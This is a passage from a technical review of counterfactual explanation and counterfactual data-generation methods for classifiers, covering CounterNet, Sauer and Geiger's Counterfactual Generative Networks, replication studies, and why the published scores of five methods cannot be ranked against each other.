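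A developer can also mark a feature such as age as unchangeable, and the method exempts it from the penalty. This usually makes the classifier rely less on that feature. With age marked unchangeable, the changes people needed to make became 66% smaller on one credit dataset and 18% larger on another. Other features can still stand in for age. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that a model's owner could misuse the technique to base decisions on features that disadvantaged people find harder to change.

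### Other self-explaining models and the lack of independent tests

Other researchers have built predictors that produce their own counterfactuals. Yan and Wang's *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) describes one for measurements over time, intended for uses such as health care and autonomous driving. *HyConEx* (2025) describes a classifier for tabular data that can output a counterfactual for every other class at once. It took 0.003 seconds on Moons, a small synthetic dataset, compared with 2,725 seconds for Wachter and colleagues' method.

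In the conference version's results, VCNet (2022) comes closest to matching CounterNet's performance. Both had 100% validity on all four main datasets. CounterNet's counterfactuals were closer to the query on all four, while VCNet's were closer to real records on three, by a wide margin on Adult (0.19 for VCNet against 0.64 for CounterNet). Guo and colleagues list VCNet among the post-hoc methods, although the title of the VCNet paper includes the phrase "a self-explaining model".

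Self-explaining models are hard to benchmark. A benchmark normally fixes one classifier and asks each method to explain it, but each of these models includes its own classifier, so a difference in distance may come from the explanation or from the classifier's decision boundary. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) used one classifier design for all the methods it compared except VCNet, which needed a slightly different one. The paper also used its own implementation of VCNet because its authors found no public code. The figures for CounterNet in both versions of its paper and in *RoCourseNet* all come from the group that invented it. An independent test would be most informative if it also ran the post-hoc methods on CounterNet's predictor.

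## What do Sauer and Geiger's counterfactual images do for a classifier?

Sauer and Geiger, at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, generate counterfactual images to repair classifiers that rely on the wrong feature. A counterfactual explanation can show a developer that a classifier has this problem, but it doesn't fix it. Sauer and Geiger want to prevent shortcut learning, in which a network learns the simplest pattern that predicts the labels in its training data, whether or not that pattern holds elsewhere.

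Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a classifier can recognise most of these cows by the green background. It will do just as well on new photographs from the same source, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the shortcut. Sauer and Geiger want a classifier that would still label a purple cow on the moon as a cow.

Collecting more pictures of the same kind doesn't help, because they contain the same correlation. An ordinary generator reproduces it too. Sauer and Geiger trained a VAE on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own colour, and found that shape and colour changed together as they moved through its latent space. If all the zeros in the training data are red, such a model can't produce a green one.

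### Drawing shape, texture and background separately

Their Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN) is a structural causal model of a picture with three learned mechanisms. The shape mechanism outputs a mask, which is 1 where the object is and 0 elsewhere. The texture mechanism outputs a foreground, a picture filled from edge to edge with the object's surface. The background mechanism outputs a scene without the object. A fixed formula then combines them at every pixel:

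image = mask × foreground + (1 − mask) × background

Each learned mechanism receives random noise and a class label. In the version for ImageNet, each one starts as a copy of BigGAN, a GAN that can already draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes. BigGAN draws complete pictures, so each copy has to unlearn most of what it does. Four kinds of loss bring this about together:

- The reconstruction loss compares the combined image with a picture that an unchanged BigGAN draws from the same noise and label. It compares both the pixels and the features that a recognition network extracts from them. The CGN never trains on real photographs.
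- The shape loss has two terms. A second pretrained network, U2-Net, finds the most eye-catching object in the shape mechanism's picture and turns it into a mask. One term penalises mask values between 0 and 1 by their entropy, which is highest at 0.5. The other is meant to keep the object between 10% and 90% of the image.
- The texture loss uses 36 small patches from where the mask is highest. It arranges them in a grid, enlarges the grid to full size and trains the foreground to resemble it. The grid preserves details such as an eye but not the animal's outline.
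- The background loss runs U2-Net on the background mechanism's picture and penalises any object it finds. Over the course of training, the object shrinks and disappears, and the mechanism fills the gap.

The printed formula for the object's size contains a mistake. With m for the average mask value and τ = 0.1, it reads

max(0, τ − m) + max(0, m − τ)

which is zero only when the object covers exactly 10% of the image. The second term should evidently be max(0, m − (1 − τ)).

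Sauer and Geiger tested the losses by removing one at a time. They measured picture quality with the Inception score, which is higher for realistic and varied pictures. BigGAN scored 202.9 and the complete CGN 130.2. Without the shape loss the score fell to 85.9, and without the reconstruction loss to 38.4. Removing the texture loss raised the score to 198.4, but only because the separation had failed. The mask covered about 90% of the picture, so the texture mechanism was generating what BigGAN generates. Without the background loss the mask shrank to about 10%, and the background mechanism generated nearly the whole picture.

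The version for handwritten digits needs no pretrained networks. A second texture mechanism replaces the background mechanism, and an extra layer cuts textures into patches and shuffles them, which destroys any digit shape.

### A separate label for each mechanism

The three mechanisms always receive the same label during training, but afterwards each can receive a different one. With 1,000 classes, this allows a billion combinations. Given "ostrich" for the shape, "strawberry" for the texture and a diving scene for the background, the CGN generates an underwater ostrich with the texture of a strawberry. An ordinary classifier labels this picture "strawberry".

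The images are sometimes flawed. For very small objects, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture still contains a lot of sky. The background sometimes keeps a trace of the original object, such as a dog's snout, though the new object usually covers it. The method also assumes that an image has one main object in front of a background, which Sauer and Geiger expect not to hold for crowded scenes and medical images.

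Sauer and Geiger use these pictures to train a classifier with three heads, separate final layers on top of a shared network. For the strawberry ostrich, the correct answer is "ostrich" for the shape head, "strawberry" for the texture head and the diving class for the background head. Since the three labels are drawn independently, texture carries no information about the shape label, and the shape head can't reduce its loss by using texture. Half of each training batch is real photographs. Training on these uses the average of the three heads, as does the final prediction.

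### Results on digits and photographs

For the digit experiments, Sauer and Geiger used three versions of MNIST. Coloured MNIST has a different colour for each digit, double-coloured MNIST adds a matching background colour, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped and veined textures. In the test images, colours and textures are random, so only the digit's shape identifies the class. Guessing is right 10% of the time. These classifiers have a single head, trained to predict the shape label.

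| Training | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original images and ordinary GAN images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| IRM, 2 environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, 5 environments | not given | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| LNTL | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| Original images and CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

The ordinary GAN images hardly helped, so the improvement came from the new combinations and not from the larger number of images. Of the two rival methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses data from several environments to find a signal that predicts the label equally well in all of them, while Learning Not to Learn (LNTL) removes a signal already identified as misleading. The CGN's user decides in advance that shape is the right signal, which is a considerable advantage in a test where only shape counts.

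Sauer and Geiger also tried to do without that advantage. They trained three classifiers on counterfactual double-coloured digits, one each for shape, digit colour and background colour, and tested them in three settings, where 90%, 95% and 100% of the colours matched the digit. The shape classifier's accuracy stayed at 85%, while the background classifier's rose from 82% to 90%. Choosing the classifier with the most stable accuracy therefore identified shape as the causal signal, whereas choosing the most accurate one would have favoured background colour in two of the three settings. Like IRM, the method still needs environments with different correlations.

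For photographs, Sauer and Geiger measured shape bias on images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. A classifier with a high shape bias tends to label these images by shape. Stylised ImageNet, an earlier way to increase shape bias, repaints the training photographs in random styles.

| Training data | Shape bias | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.1% |
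| Stylised ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet and stylised ImageNet | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 54.8% (shape head) | 74.0% (all heads) |

The texture head had a shape bias of 16.7% and the background head 22.9%, so the training did affect the heads differently. But the last row combines the shape bias of the shape head alone (54.8%) with the accuracy of the ensemble, which averages all three heads (74.0%). Without the ensemble's shape bias or the shape head's accuracy, readers can't tell how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a classifier that relies more on shape.

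The background test used photographs in nine broad classes and replaced each background with one from either the same class or a random class. The difference in accuracy between these two conditions, called the background gap, fell from 7.3 to 3.3 percentage points. Most of the reduction came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds, which fell from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by only 1.2 points, to 80.1%. The new classifier depends less on the background, but it is only slightly better at recognising objects against unfamiliar backgrounds.

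### Two attempts to replicate the results

Two student teams at the University of Amsterdam repeated the experiments. Bagad, Hilders and colleagues (2022) published theirs as *[Re] Reproducibility Study of "Counterfactual Generative Networks"*, and Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues (2022) as *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*. Both teams could download the generators that Sauer and Geiger had trained. The original paper describes training the digit classifiers on real and counterfactual images together, but the published code uses only counterfactual images, so each team tried both methods.

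| Test accuracy | Coloured | Double-coloured | Wildlife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Bagad and colleagues, downloaded generator | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| The same, without real images | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues, downloaded generator | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues, newly trained generator | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |
| The same, without real images | 43.9% | 87.9% | 75.3% |

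The downloaded generators mostly reproduced the published figures, but training a new generator was much less reliable. On coloured MNIST, a classifier trained only on the new generator's images reached 43.9%, not far above the 35.9% from ordinary training. Ankit and colleagues saw the digits lose their shape and suspected that the published settings differed from those used for the original results. Bagad and colleagues had similar trouble, and some of their masks turned into a black disc surrounded by white. They added a penalty for mask pixels near the edge of the picture, which raised the average accuracy on coloured MNIST to 89.8%.

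Neither team had the resources to train classifiers on the full ImageNet, so they used ImageNet-mini, which has the same 1,000 classes but only about 35,000 training images. Bagad and colleagues measured a shape bias of 49.1% for the shape head, 20.5% for the texture head and 25.7% for the background head, which follows the original pattern. Their background gap was 4.9 points. But Ankit and colleagues found no gain, with a shape bias of 47.0% for the shape head and 48.1% for an ordinary classifier. Their three-headed classifier was right on only 11.4% of the test images, compared with 73.1% for the ordinary one.

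Since both teams used the downloaded ImageNet generator, the difference probably comes from how they trained or tested the classifiers. Bagad and colleagues reached 56.2% accuracy on the same small dataset. In the background test, Ankit and colleagues' baseline, an ordinary classifier, scored 6.4% and 7.7% on the altered photographs, below the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. This suggests an error in the setup, so Ankit and colleagues' ImageNet results are weak evidence against the method.

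Bagad and colleagues got a more worrying result when they ran the three-headed classifier on three image collections that are difficult for ordinary classifiers. It did worse than a standard network on all of them, with 11.8% against 24.1% on sketches, 17.2% against 19.2% on stylised pictures and 1.4% against 3.4% on unusually hard photographs. But the standard network had trained on the full ImageNet, whereas theirs had undergone further training on the small version. A fair comparison would include a network given the same further training without counterfactual images.

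The replications also cast doubt on two details. When Bagad and colleagues removed the texture loss, the average mask value was 0.4 instead of 0.9, so the mask had not collapsed. The textures still contained pieces of background, which supports the need for the loss but shows that the average mask value is a poor test of separation. The claimed training time of 12 hours on one graphics card was hard to match. Ankit and colleagues estimated 167 hours with the default settings, while Bagad and colleagues found a second settings file that reduced the time to about 20 hours.

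### What do the three heads explain?

Sauer and Geiger's classifier experiments measure accuracy and bias. Although they present their work as a step towards "more robust and interpretable classifiers", they did not test whether people understand the three-headed classifier better than an ordinary one.

The heads do let a developer see how much each one contributed to a decision, because the final score of each class is the average of the logarithms of the three heads' probabilities. Suppose the shape head gives 70% to "ostrich" and 10% to "strawberry", the texture head 5% and 90%, and the background head 10% and 5%. In log-probability, "ostrich" leads by 1.95 on shape and 0.69 on background, but "strawberry" leads by 2.89 on texture and so wins narrowly. A disagreement like this could also warn a user that the picture is unusual.

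This breakdown is informative only to the extent that each head relies on its own cue. The shape head's shape bias of 54.8% means that it often relies on something other than shape, so its output can't be taken as a measure of what shape contributed. Training on real photographs, in which all three cues usually agree, may be part of the reason. The breakdown also describes only the new classifier, so a developer can't use it to understand an existing one.

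Bagad and colleagues examined the classifiers more directly with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that influence a prediction. On all three digit datasets, the highlighted areas overlapped more with the digit when the classifier had trained on counterfactual images. They also use an example with bears to connect counterfactual training images to counterfactual explanations. Most polar bears appear on snow, so a counterfactual explanation for the label "black bear" might add snow and leave the fur black. This would reveal that the classifier relies on the background, and training on bears with swapped backgrounds could then reduce that reliance.

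The CGN could also be used to explain an existing classifier. A developer could generate an image of a cow on grass, change only the background to a beach, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. If the answer changed, the second image would be a counterfactual explanation for the first. Sauer and Geiger did not run this test on a large scale, and it would work only on images the CGN generated, because the CGN has no encoder to convert a real photograph into noise and labels.

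### Are the images counterfactuals in Pearl's sense?

An intervention concerns a whole population, while a counterfactual keeps the noise of one observed case, as Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*. For example, we ask about an intervention when we ask what cows on beaches look like, and about a counterfactual when we ask what one particular cow would look like on a beach.

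Sauer and Geiger describe their procedure in two ways. Their definition holds the noise fixed and changes the labels, which answers the second question. Later, they write that they redraw both the noise and the label separately for each mechanism. This produces a different cow on a beach, which is a sample from an intervention.

With the noise fixed, the CGN's images are counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, but only of other images the CGN has generated. Abduction, the step that infers the noise, is trivial for generated images because their noise is already known, but the CGN can't perform it for a real photograph. The model also assumes that shape, texture and background never influence one another, so moving a cow to a snowfield doesn't add snow to its hooves.

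Whether the noise stays the same matters less for training a classifier, because choosing the labels independently breaks the link between cows and grass either way. Sauer and Geiger still found that using several pictures per noise vector worked better than using one, and they suspect that this gives the classifier a more stable signal.

### Testing a counterfactual without knowing the right answer

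There is usually no correct picture to compare a counterfactual image with, because nobody can photograph the same cow at the same instant on a beach. In *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) instead test properties that every counterfactual in Pearl's theory must have. Let f(x, a, b) be the picture a model returns when it changes the attributes of picture x from a to b.

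- Composition: changing nothing returns the same picture, so f(x, a, a) = x.
- Reversibility: changing an attribute and then changing it back returns the original, so f(f(x, a, b), b, a) = x. In this form, the rule applies only when the picture and its attributes determine the noise exactly.
- Effectiveness: the new picture has the attributes b.

Measuring the first two requires only a distance between pictures, but measuring effectiveness requires another network to identify the attributes in the new picture. Monteiro and colleagues tested several models on digits with random colours. The table gives the distance from the original when no attribute was changed (lower is better) and the share of pictures that showed the requested digit.

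| Model | Composition: distance | Effectiveness: correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the input unchanged | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.04 | 97.1% |
| VAE | 5.98 | 98.7% |
| GAN trained to preserve the input | 4.92 | 94.3% |

The first two rows show why one test isn't enough. A model that returns every image unchanged has perfect composition, while a VAE without its encoder draws the right digit but in a different handwriting style. Monteiro and colleagues did not test the CGN, but with redrawn noise it should behave like the VAE without an encoder, with good effectiveness and poor composition. Even the complete VAE gradually lost the original image, reaching a distance of 17.36 after ten edits that should have changed nothing.

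They also trained models on digits whose colours depended on the digit, as in coloured MNIST. When a VAE trained this way changed the digit, it changed the colour too. The average error in hue was 10.7% of the colour range, compared with 1.3% for a VAE trained on random colours. Resampling the training data to balance digits and colours reduced the error only to 6.4%, because it could not sample combinations that never occurred. When 1% of the digits had random colours, resampling reduced the error to 2.3%.

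These tests can reveal a bad counterfactual, but they can't prove that the causal assumptions behind a counterfactual are right, because different causal models can generate exactly the same data, as Monteiro and colleagues point out. The network that reads the attributes may also have learned shortcuts. When they trained it on the biased digits with 1% exceptions, its accuracy at reading digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

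### Correlations that the three mechanisms can't separate

A confounder is a common cause that makes two features occur together. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues objected that a network with fixed mechanisms for shape, texture and background can't handle confounding between other features. They added stroke thickness to the coloured digits, making 0 to 4 thin and 5 to 9 thick in the training data. In the CGN, thickness is part of the mask. A shape mechanism trained only on thin zeros will draw thin zeros whatever labels the other mechanisms receive, so the classifier can still use thickness as a shortcut.

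They measure the confounding between two features A and B by comparing what one feature predicts about the other with what happens under an intervention:

E[log(p(A|B) / p(A|do(B)))] + E[log(p(B|A) / p(B|do(A)))]

Here E is the average over the data, and do(B) means setting B from outside. In their causal model, the features have common causes but don't affect one another. Setting B therefore doesn't change A, so p(A|do(B)) equals p(A) and the sum becomes twice the mutual information between A and B. If there are two equally common digits and two colours, and 95% of the images show a digit in its usual colour, the measure is 1.43 bits. Adding a copy of every image in the other colour reduces the measure to zero.

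Reddy and colleagues then treat ordinary correlation as an equivalent measure, which isn't correct in general. If A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B is A², their correlation is zero even though A determines B.

Their own method, CONIC, learns one change at a time. To make more red digits, for example, it trains a network on sevens, most of which are red, to turn the others red. A second network reverses the change, and a loss penalises differences between the restored image and the original. Two further networks check that the colour has changed and the digit has not. CONIC then applies the learned change to other digits. The table shows accuracy on unconfounded test data for the digits, and on blond men for CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour.

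| Training | Coloured, with thickness | Double-coloured, with thickness | Wildlife, with thickness | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 46.4% | 43.3% | 28.3% | 70.6% |
| IRM | 55.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% | 72.3% |
| With CGN images | 42.2% | 47.5% | 43.8% | 69.3% |
| With CONIC images | 65.6% | 92.4% | 77.7% | 79.6% |

The CGN images raised accuracy on two datasets and slightly reduced it on the other two, though the reduction on CelebA is well within the variation between runs. This is a serious limitation, since correlations in real data rarely involve only three known features. Training CONIC took less than three minutes on each digit dataset, compared with more than 100 minutes for the CGN.

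The comparison favours CONIC in one respect, because CONIC uses a label for every feature it changes, while the CGN needs only the class label. On CelebA, CONIC used these labels to add 10,000 pictures of blond men, the same group that appears in the test. A developer who doesn't yet know which group is missing could not do this.

### Counterfactual training data in 2025 and 2026

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, ask when training data for medical classifiers needs causal counterfactuals. They compare three ways to change a variable. Suppose age affects the risk of a disease, and someone wants to add the disease to a patient's scan. A deterministic method changes only the disease. An undirected method may also make the patient look older, because the disease and old age occur together. A causal method leaves the age alone, since the disease doesn't cause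 ageing. If they change the age instead, the causal method updates the disease and the deterministic one doesn't.

In this classification, the CGN is deterministic because it sets every factor independently. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish changes to real images from entirely new images, which the two accounts of the CGN's noise do not clearly separate. They trained 12 generators on coloured digits, one for each combination of three methods and four known causal structures, before moving on to medical data. They conclude that causal generation can tangibly improve accuracy and fairness, though it requires knowing the direction of each causal link.

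*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), by Chen, Chen and colleagues, describes a method that needs no image generator. A classifier may recognise a swan only by its head and fail when the head is hidden, even though the neck and wings are visible. The method divides a training image into regions and searches for those whose removal most shifts the prediction towards a similar class, such as from "goose" to "coot". It fills these regions with a mixture of blurred and averaged content and trains the classifier to give the original label. It keeps only altered images that the classifier still labels correctly, so they are not counterfactual explanations in the usual sense.

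With CLIP's image encoder, the method raised accuracy on ImageNet from 71.4% to 77.1%, and on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons and other renditions, from 31.6% to 49.7%. With ResNet-101, a more conventional network, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at about 79% and accuracy on ImageNet-R rose by only 1.6 points. Most of the gain with CLIP came from the way the method fills the regions. Without Chen and colleagues' mixed filling, the counterfactual search raised accuracy on ImageNet-R only to 34.8%. Their ablation table doesn't include results for the same filling in randomly chosen regions, which would show how much the search contributes. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as usual.

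Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, described by Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, connects explanation and repair most closely. Their example is a hair classifier, blond or not blond, trained on data with very few blond men. The method generates a counterfactual explanation for a picture of a blond woman, and the result may be a blond man, whom the classifier labels "not blond". A teacher, who can be a person with no knowledge of machine learning, sees that the hair has not changed. The method then adds the picture to the training data with the label "blond" and retrains the classifier. The paper's text also describes adding successful counterfactuals with their new label, but its printed algorithm adds only the failures.

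Unlike the CGN, this method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut beforehand, because it generates explanations for the specific classifier. It also produces examples of the missing group. Ordinary validation data may contain the same shortcut as the training data, so Bender and colleagues use the share of new counterfactuals that the teacher accepts to decide when to stop. They report better results than rival methods on five datasets, including tissue images from different hospitals and follicle counts in rat ovaries.

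In large experiments, a network trained on data without the shortcut replaces the human teacher. This makes the tests repeatable, but a developer who had such data could often train the classifier on it directly. The results with human teachers therefore matter more for practical use. The method also can't correct a shortcut that its image generator can't edit.

Speed has been another obstacle because every round needs new explanations for the training images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) calls the speed and quality of the counterfactuals the bottleneck in this kind of training. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) describes a faster generator for the same feedback loop and a teacher that works from groups of images sorted in advance, so nobody has to judge every image.

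## How do the four approaches differ?

Yang and colleagues' two methods have little in common, so the four approaches count as five methods. In the table, AIP is their search method for editing text and faces, MCS is their method for generating rows of tabular data, and CGN is Sauer and Geiger's image model.

| | Liu's method | AIP | MCS | CounterNet | CGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains or alters | A finished classifier | A finished classifier | A finished classifier | A classifier trained together with the generator | A classifier trained afterwards on the generated images |
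| Meaning of "counterfactual" | An edit that changes the prediction | An edit that changes the prediction | A similar row with the desired prediction, optionally with causal links between columns | A similar row with the opposite prediction | A picture with a changed causal mechanism, whatever the classifier predicts |
| Access needed | The classifier's gradients and a generator; attribute labels are optional | The classifier's gradients and a generator trained on labelled attributes | The classifier's gradients and training data; a causal structure is optional | Labelled training data and control over training | Class labels, an assumed causal structure and control over training; pretrained networks for photographs |
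| Main computing | For every query | For every query | Once, in advance | Once, while training the classifier | Once, before training the classifier |
| Data | Pictures | Short texts and pictures | Tables | Tables | Pictures of one main object |
| What a person receives | An edited picture | An edited text or picture | One or more changed table rows | A prediction and a changed table row | A classifier with separate heads for shape, texture and background |

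### Access, knowledge and time

Researchers use the term "black box" in two ways. Guo and colleagues use it for a company's private model, whose weights and training data outsiders can't see, and they describe post-hoc methods as designed for such models. Yang and colleagues also use the term for the networks that AIP explains, but AIP needs a network's weights to compute gradients through it. MCS and the method of Liu and colleagues also need the weights. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs can't use any of these three methods as published. They could train a copy to imitate the model and explain the copy, but the copy may behave differently from the model.

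The methods also depend on different kinds of human knowledge. For faces, Yang and colleagues chose 13 of CelebA's 40 attributes, and AIP can identify a cue only if it is on that list. Liu and colleagues' method can work without labels by searching a latent vector, but then a person has to work out what changed in the edited picture. The CGN needs no attribute labels, but Sauer and Geiger assume that they know the causal structure. They acknowledge that other methods for separating the factors of an image assume much less. CounterNet needs only an ordinary labelled table, which contains no information about which changes are possible in practice.

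Amortised generation saves time only if there are many queries. At the speeds that Guo and colleagues measured on the Adult dataset for CounterNet and for Wachter and colleagues' search, it takes roughly 2,500 explanations to make up for an extra hour of training. A developer has to train MCS or CounterNet again for each new classifier, so each classifier needs enough queries of its own to make up for the training time. AIP's encoder and decoder don't depend on the target classifier, so an auditor could use the same pair to examine ten age classifiers. The CGN's pictures can be reused in the same way.

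### A third meaning of "counterfactual"

Liu, Yang, Guo and their colleagues require a counterfactual to change the prediction, while Sauer and Geiger require it to change a causal mechanism. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) defines a counterfactual as a version of an input that differs from the original only in a few meaningful concepts. Shukla's example is an experiment in which university faculty assessed identical applications for a lab manager's job, some from "John" and some from "Jennifer", and favoured John.

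By this definition, a photograph with glasses added is a counterfactual even if the classifier's prediction stays the same. The unchanged prediction is a useful result, though it would count as a failure in a search for a changed prediction. A CGN picture in which only the background changes fits the definition well, but Liu and colleagues' edited faces fit it poorly because several attributes changed at once.

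The choice of definition also affects what researchers can measure. The CGN's pictures have no validity score because they are generated without a desired prediction. Researchers have to judge them in other ways, such as by their effect on a classifier trained on them.

### An age classifier that relies on glasses

The following example is hypothetical. A classifier sorts photographs of faces into young and old, and has learned to treat glasses as a sign of age.

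Liu and colleagues' method can expose the cue, as it probably did for their own classifier. The user holds the young/old attribute fixed, starts from young faces without glasses, and searches for edits that change the classifier's answer to "old". But if the user starts from old faces without glasses and searches towards "young", there are no glasses to remove, so the cue stays hidden.

AIP can expose the cue or hide it, depending on which attributes are free to change. Suppose the generator has one control for apparent age and another for glasses, where 0 means no glasses and 1 means fully visible ones. Raising the age control by u and the glasses control by g raises the classifier's score by 3u + 2g, and a young face needs 1.5 more points to be classified as old. If both controls are free, the smallest change in straight-line distance is u = 0.35 and g = 0.23. The result is a somewhat older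 face with faint frames, and most people would attribute the new classification to the ageing. If the age control is fixed, g must rise by 0.75, which makes the glasses easy to notice.

Fixing the age control may not be enough, because AIP also changes unnamed features, some of which may affect wrinkles. If the user fixes those features too, AIP becomes nearly the same as Liu and colleagues' method. In Yang and colleagues' example of an age classifier, both the young/old attribute and glasses could change, but glasses were not among the attributes that changed most. The classifier may have ignored glasses, or leaving the age attribute free may have hidden its reliance on them.

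Finding glasses in the edited pictures would not prove that the classifier responds to them either. Shukla warns that generators can introduce false links between attributes, such as gender and makeup. A generator trained on photographs in which mostly older people wear glasses might add wrinkles along with the glasses, and the classifier might be responding to the wrinkles. Photographs of the same people with and without glasses would avoid this problem because they don't involve a generator.

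MCS and CounterNet would need a table that describes each face in columns, such as glasses, hair colour and beard. CelebA's attribute labels could supply one, but the age classifier takes pixels as input, so a developer would have to train a second classifier on the table. If the second classifier's prediction changed when "glasses" went from no to yes, this would show that it relies on glasses, but the image classifier might not. The explanation would be useful only if the developer already intended to predict age from the table.

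The CGN has no mechanism for glasses, so a developer would have to add one that draws them separately from the face. An earlier model by Kocaoglu and colleagues, which Sauer and Geiger mention, may be a better starting point. That model first generates labels such as "mustache" and "young" and then draws a matching face, so it can produce unusual combinations such as women with mustaches. Sauer and Geiger could not use this approach because labels for shape are hard to obtain, but CelebA already has labels for glasses.

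The developer would then use the generated pictures to train the classifier to stop relying on glasses. Suppose the original photographs show equal numbers of young and old people, and 30% of the old people and 5% of the young people wear glasses. A person with glasses is then old 86% of the time, so the classifier benefits from using glasses as a cue. If the generated pictures put glasses on half of each group, glasses carry no information about age in those pictures. But if half of the training set still consists of real photographs, a person with glasses is old 59% of the time across the whole set, so the classifier still benefits somewhat from using the cue.

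Removing the real photographs can lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. Sauer and Geiger report that a network trained only on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds had a background gap of just 0.2 percentage points, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 73.3%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on ImageNet. They think its smaller training set may explain the lower accuracy. Training on both ImageNet and CGN images left a larger gap but kept accuracy at 94.2%.

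### Which method suits whom?

An auditor who wants to know what somebody else's image classifier relies on should start with Liu and colleagues' method. It leaves the classifier unchanged, and the auditor can rule out the obvious edit by holding an attribute fixed. The owner has to provide the weights for the search, but the auditor can test any cue it suggests without them, for example by adding glasses to 1,000 faces and counting how often the classifier's answer changes. For reviews and other short texts, AIP is the only one of the five methods that applies. CounterNet is a poor choice for an audit because it explains its own predictor instead of an existing one.

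A rejected loan applicant needs a changed table row, which is easily turned into a list of changes. CounterNet can provide one if the lender builds its model with it, and MCS can provide several for an existing neural network. The lender should check every suggestion before sending it, since neither method does. Guo and colleagues also recommend that a trained official relay the explanations for now, partly because some could reinforce prejudices about race or gender.

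The speed of these two methods mostly benefits the lender. An applicant who has waited days for a decision won't mind if the explanation takes another second, so a slower search that changes fewer features, such as DiCE, may serve them better.

A developer can use Liu and colleagues' method or AIP to look for shortcuts that nobody had thought of, then train the classifier on images like those of the CGN to reduce its reliance on them. The CGN is less helpful for the first step because its user has to decide in advance which features to separate.

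A scientist could use Liu and colleagues' method for its original purpose, choosing experimental settings, but only with a generator whose controls correspond to laboratory settings. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on digits and faces.

A scientist should also treat the edited settings as a suggestion for the next experiment. If a laboratory raised its furnace temperature in the same month that it changed its powder supplier, a network trained on the results could associate the higher temperature with an improvement that came from the powder. A search through that network would then return settings with an even higher temperature. A structural causal model is better for predicting the effect of a change if the scientist knows how the settings affect one another.

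### Why the published scores can't be ranked

No measure appears in all five papers. Liu and colleagues give no scores for their explanations, and Sauer and Geiger score the classifiers they trained. The other three papers report speed, but only the AIP and CounterNet papers report how often the prediction changed on real data.

The methods have different goals. Yang and colleagues want counterfactuals that fit the distribution of real data. Sauer and Geiger want the CGN to produce images outside it, such as a mushroom with the texture of a barrel, so they consider the usual measure of realism unsuitable for their counterfactual images. A plausibility score would penalise the CGN for producing these images, even though they are intended.

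The MCS and CounterNet papers come closest to sharing a test, because both use the Adult dataset. But the two groups used different numbers of people from it, trained different classifiers, encoded the numerical features differently and measured different distances.

The choice of distance alone can change which of two counterfactuals is closer to the query. For example, a table might have 20 numerical features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and one categorical feature stored as a group of 1s and 0s. Counterfactual A changes only the category, which flips one 1 and one 0, while counterfactual B changes every numerical feature by 0.15. Under the Manhattan distance, which Guo and colleagues use, A is closer (2 versus 3). Under straight-line distance, which Yang and colleagues use for MCS, B is closer (0.67 versus 1.41).

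Comparing the methods through a shared baseline such as DiCE doesn't work either. DiCE produced valid counterfactuals for only 53.5% of the people in Adult in Guo and colleagues' tests, but its validity averaged 100% over six datasets, including Adult, in the FlowCF comparison. *CounterFlowNet* uses two versions of Adult, one with each numerical feature divided into 4 ranges and the other with each divided into 64. Furman and colleagues warn that apparent differences between methods may come from how researchers set up their experiments.

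None of the five papers tests its method against those in the other four, and no later study appears to have compared any of these methods with each other. The AIP paper does cite Liu and colleagues, the MCS paper cites AIP, and the CounterNet paper cites MCS.

Guo and colleagues left MCS out because of its similarity to C-CHVAE, but Yang and colleagues had reported that the two were similar in distance, not validity. C-CHVAE keeps searching until it finds a valid counterfactual or runs out of attempts, and it reached 100% validity on five of Guo and colleagues' six datasets. MCS outputs a row without checking that it is valid, so it may not match C-CHVAE's validity even if its distances are similar.

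CounterNet, at least, has been compared directly with a later method, VCNet, both by its own inventors and in *VCNet (2022)*. Furman and colleagues' benchmark would be a more neutral test because it fixes the data splits, preprocessing and classifier, but none of the five methods is among the 14 it covers.

MCS could be added to that benchmark fairly easily because it can explain any differentiable classifier. CounterNet includes its own predictor, so researchers would also have to run the other methods on that predictor. Liu and colleagues' method and AIP would be the easiest pair to compare, since both used AttGAN with 13 attributes on CelebA. Researchers could train one age classifier deliberately biased towards glasses, hold the young/old attribute fixed for both methods, and count how often each one reveals the bias. The CGN would need a separate test of how much of the bias remains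 after retraining.

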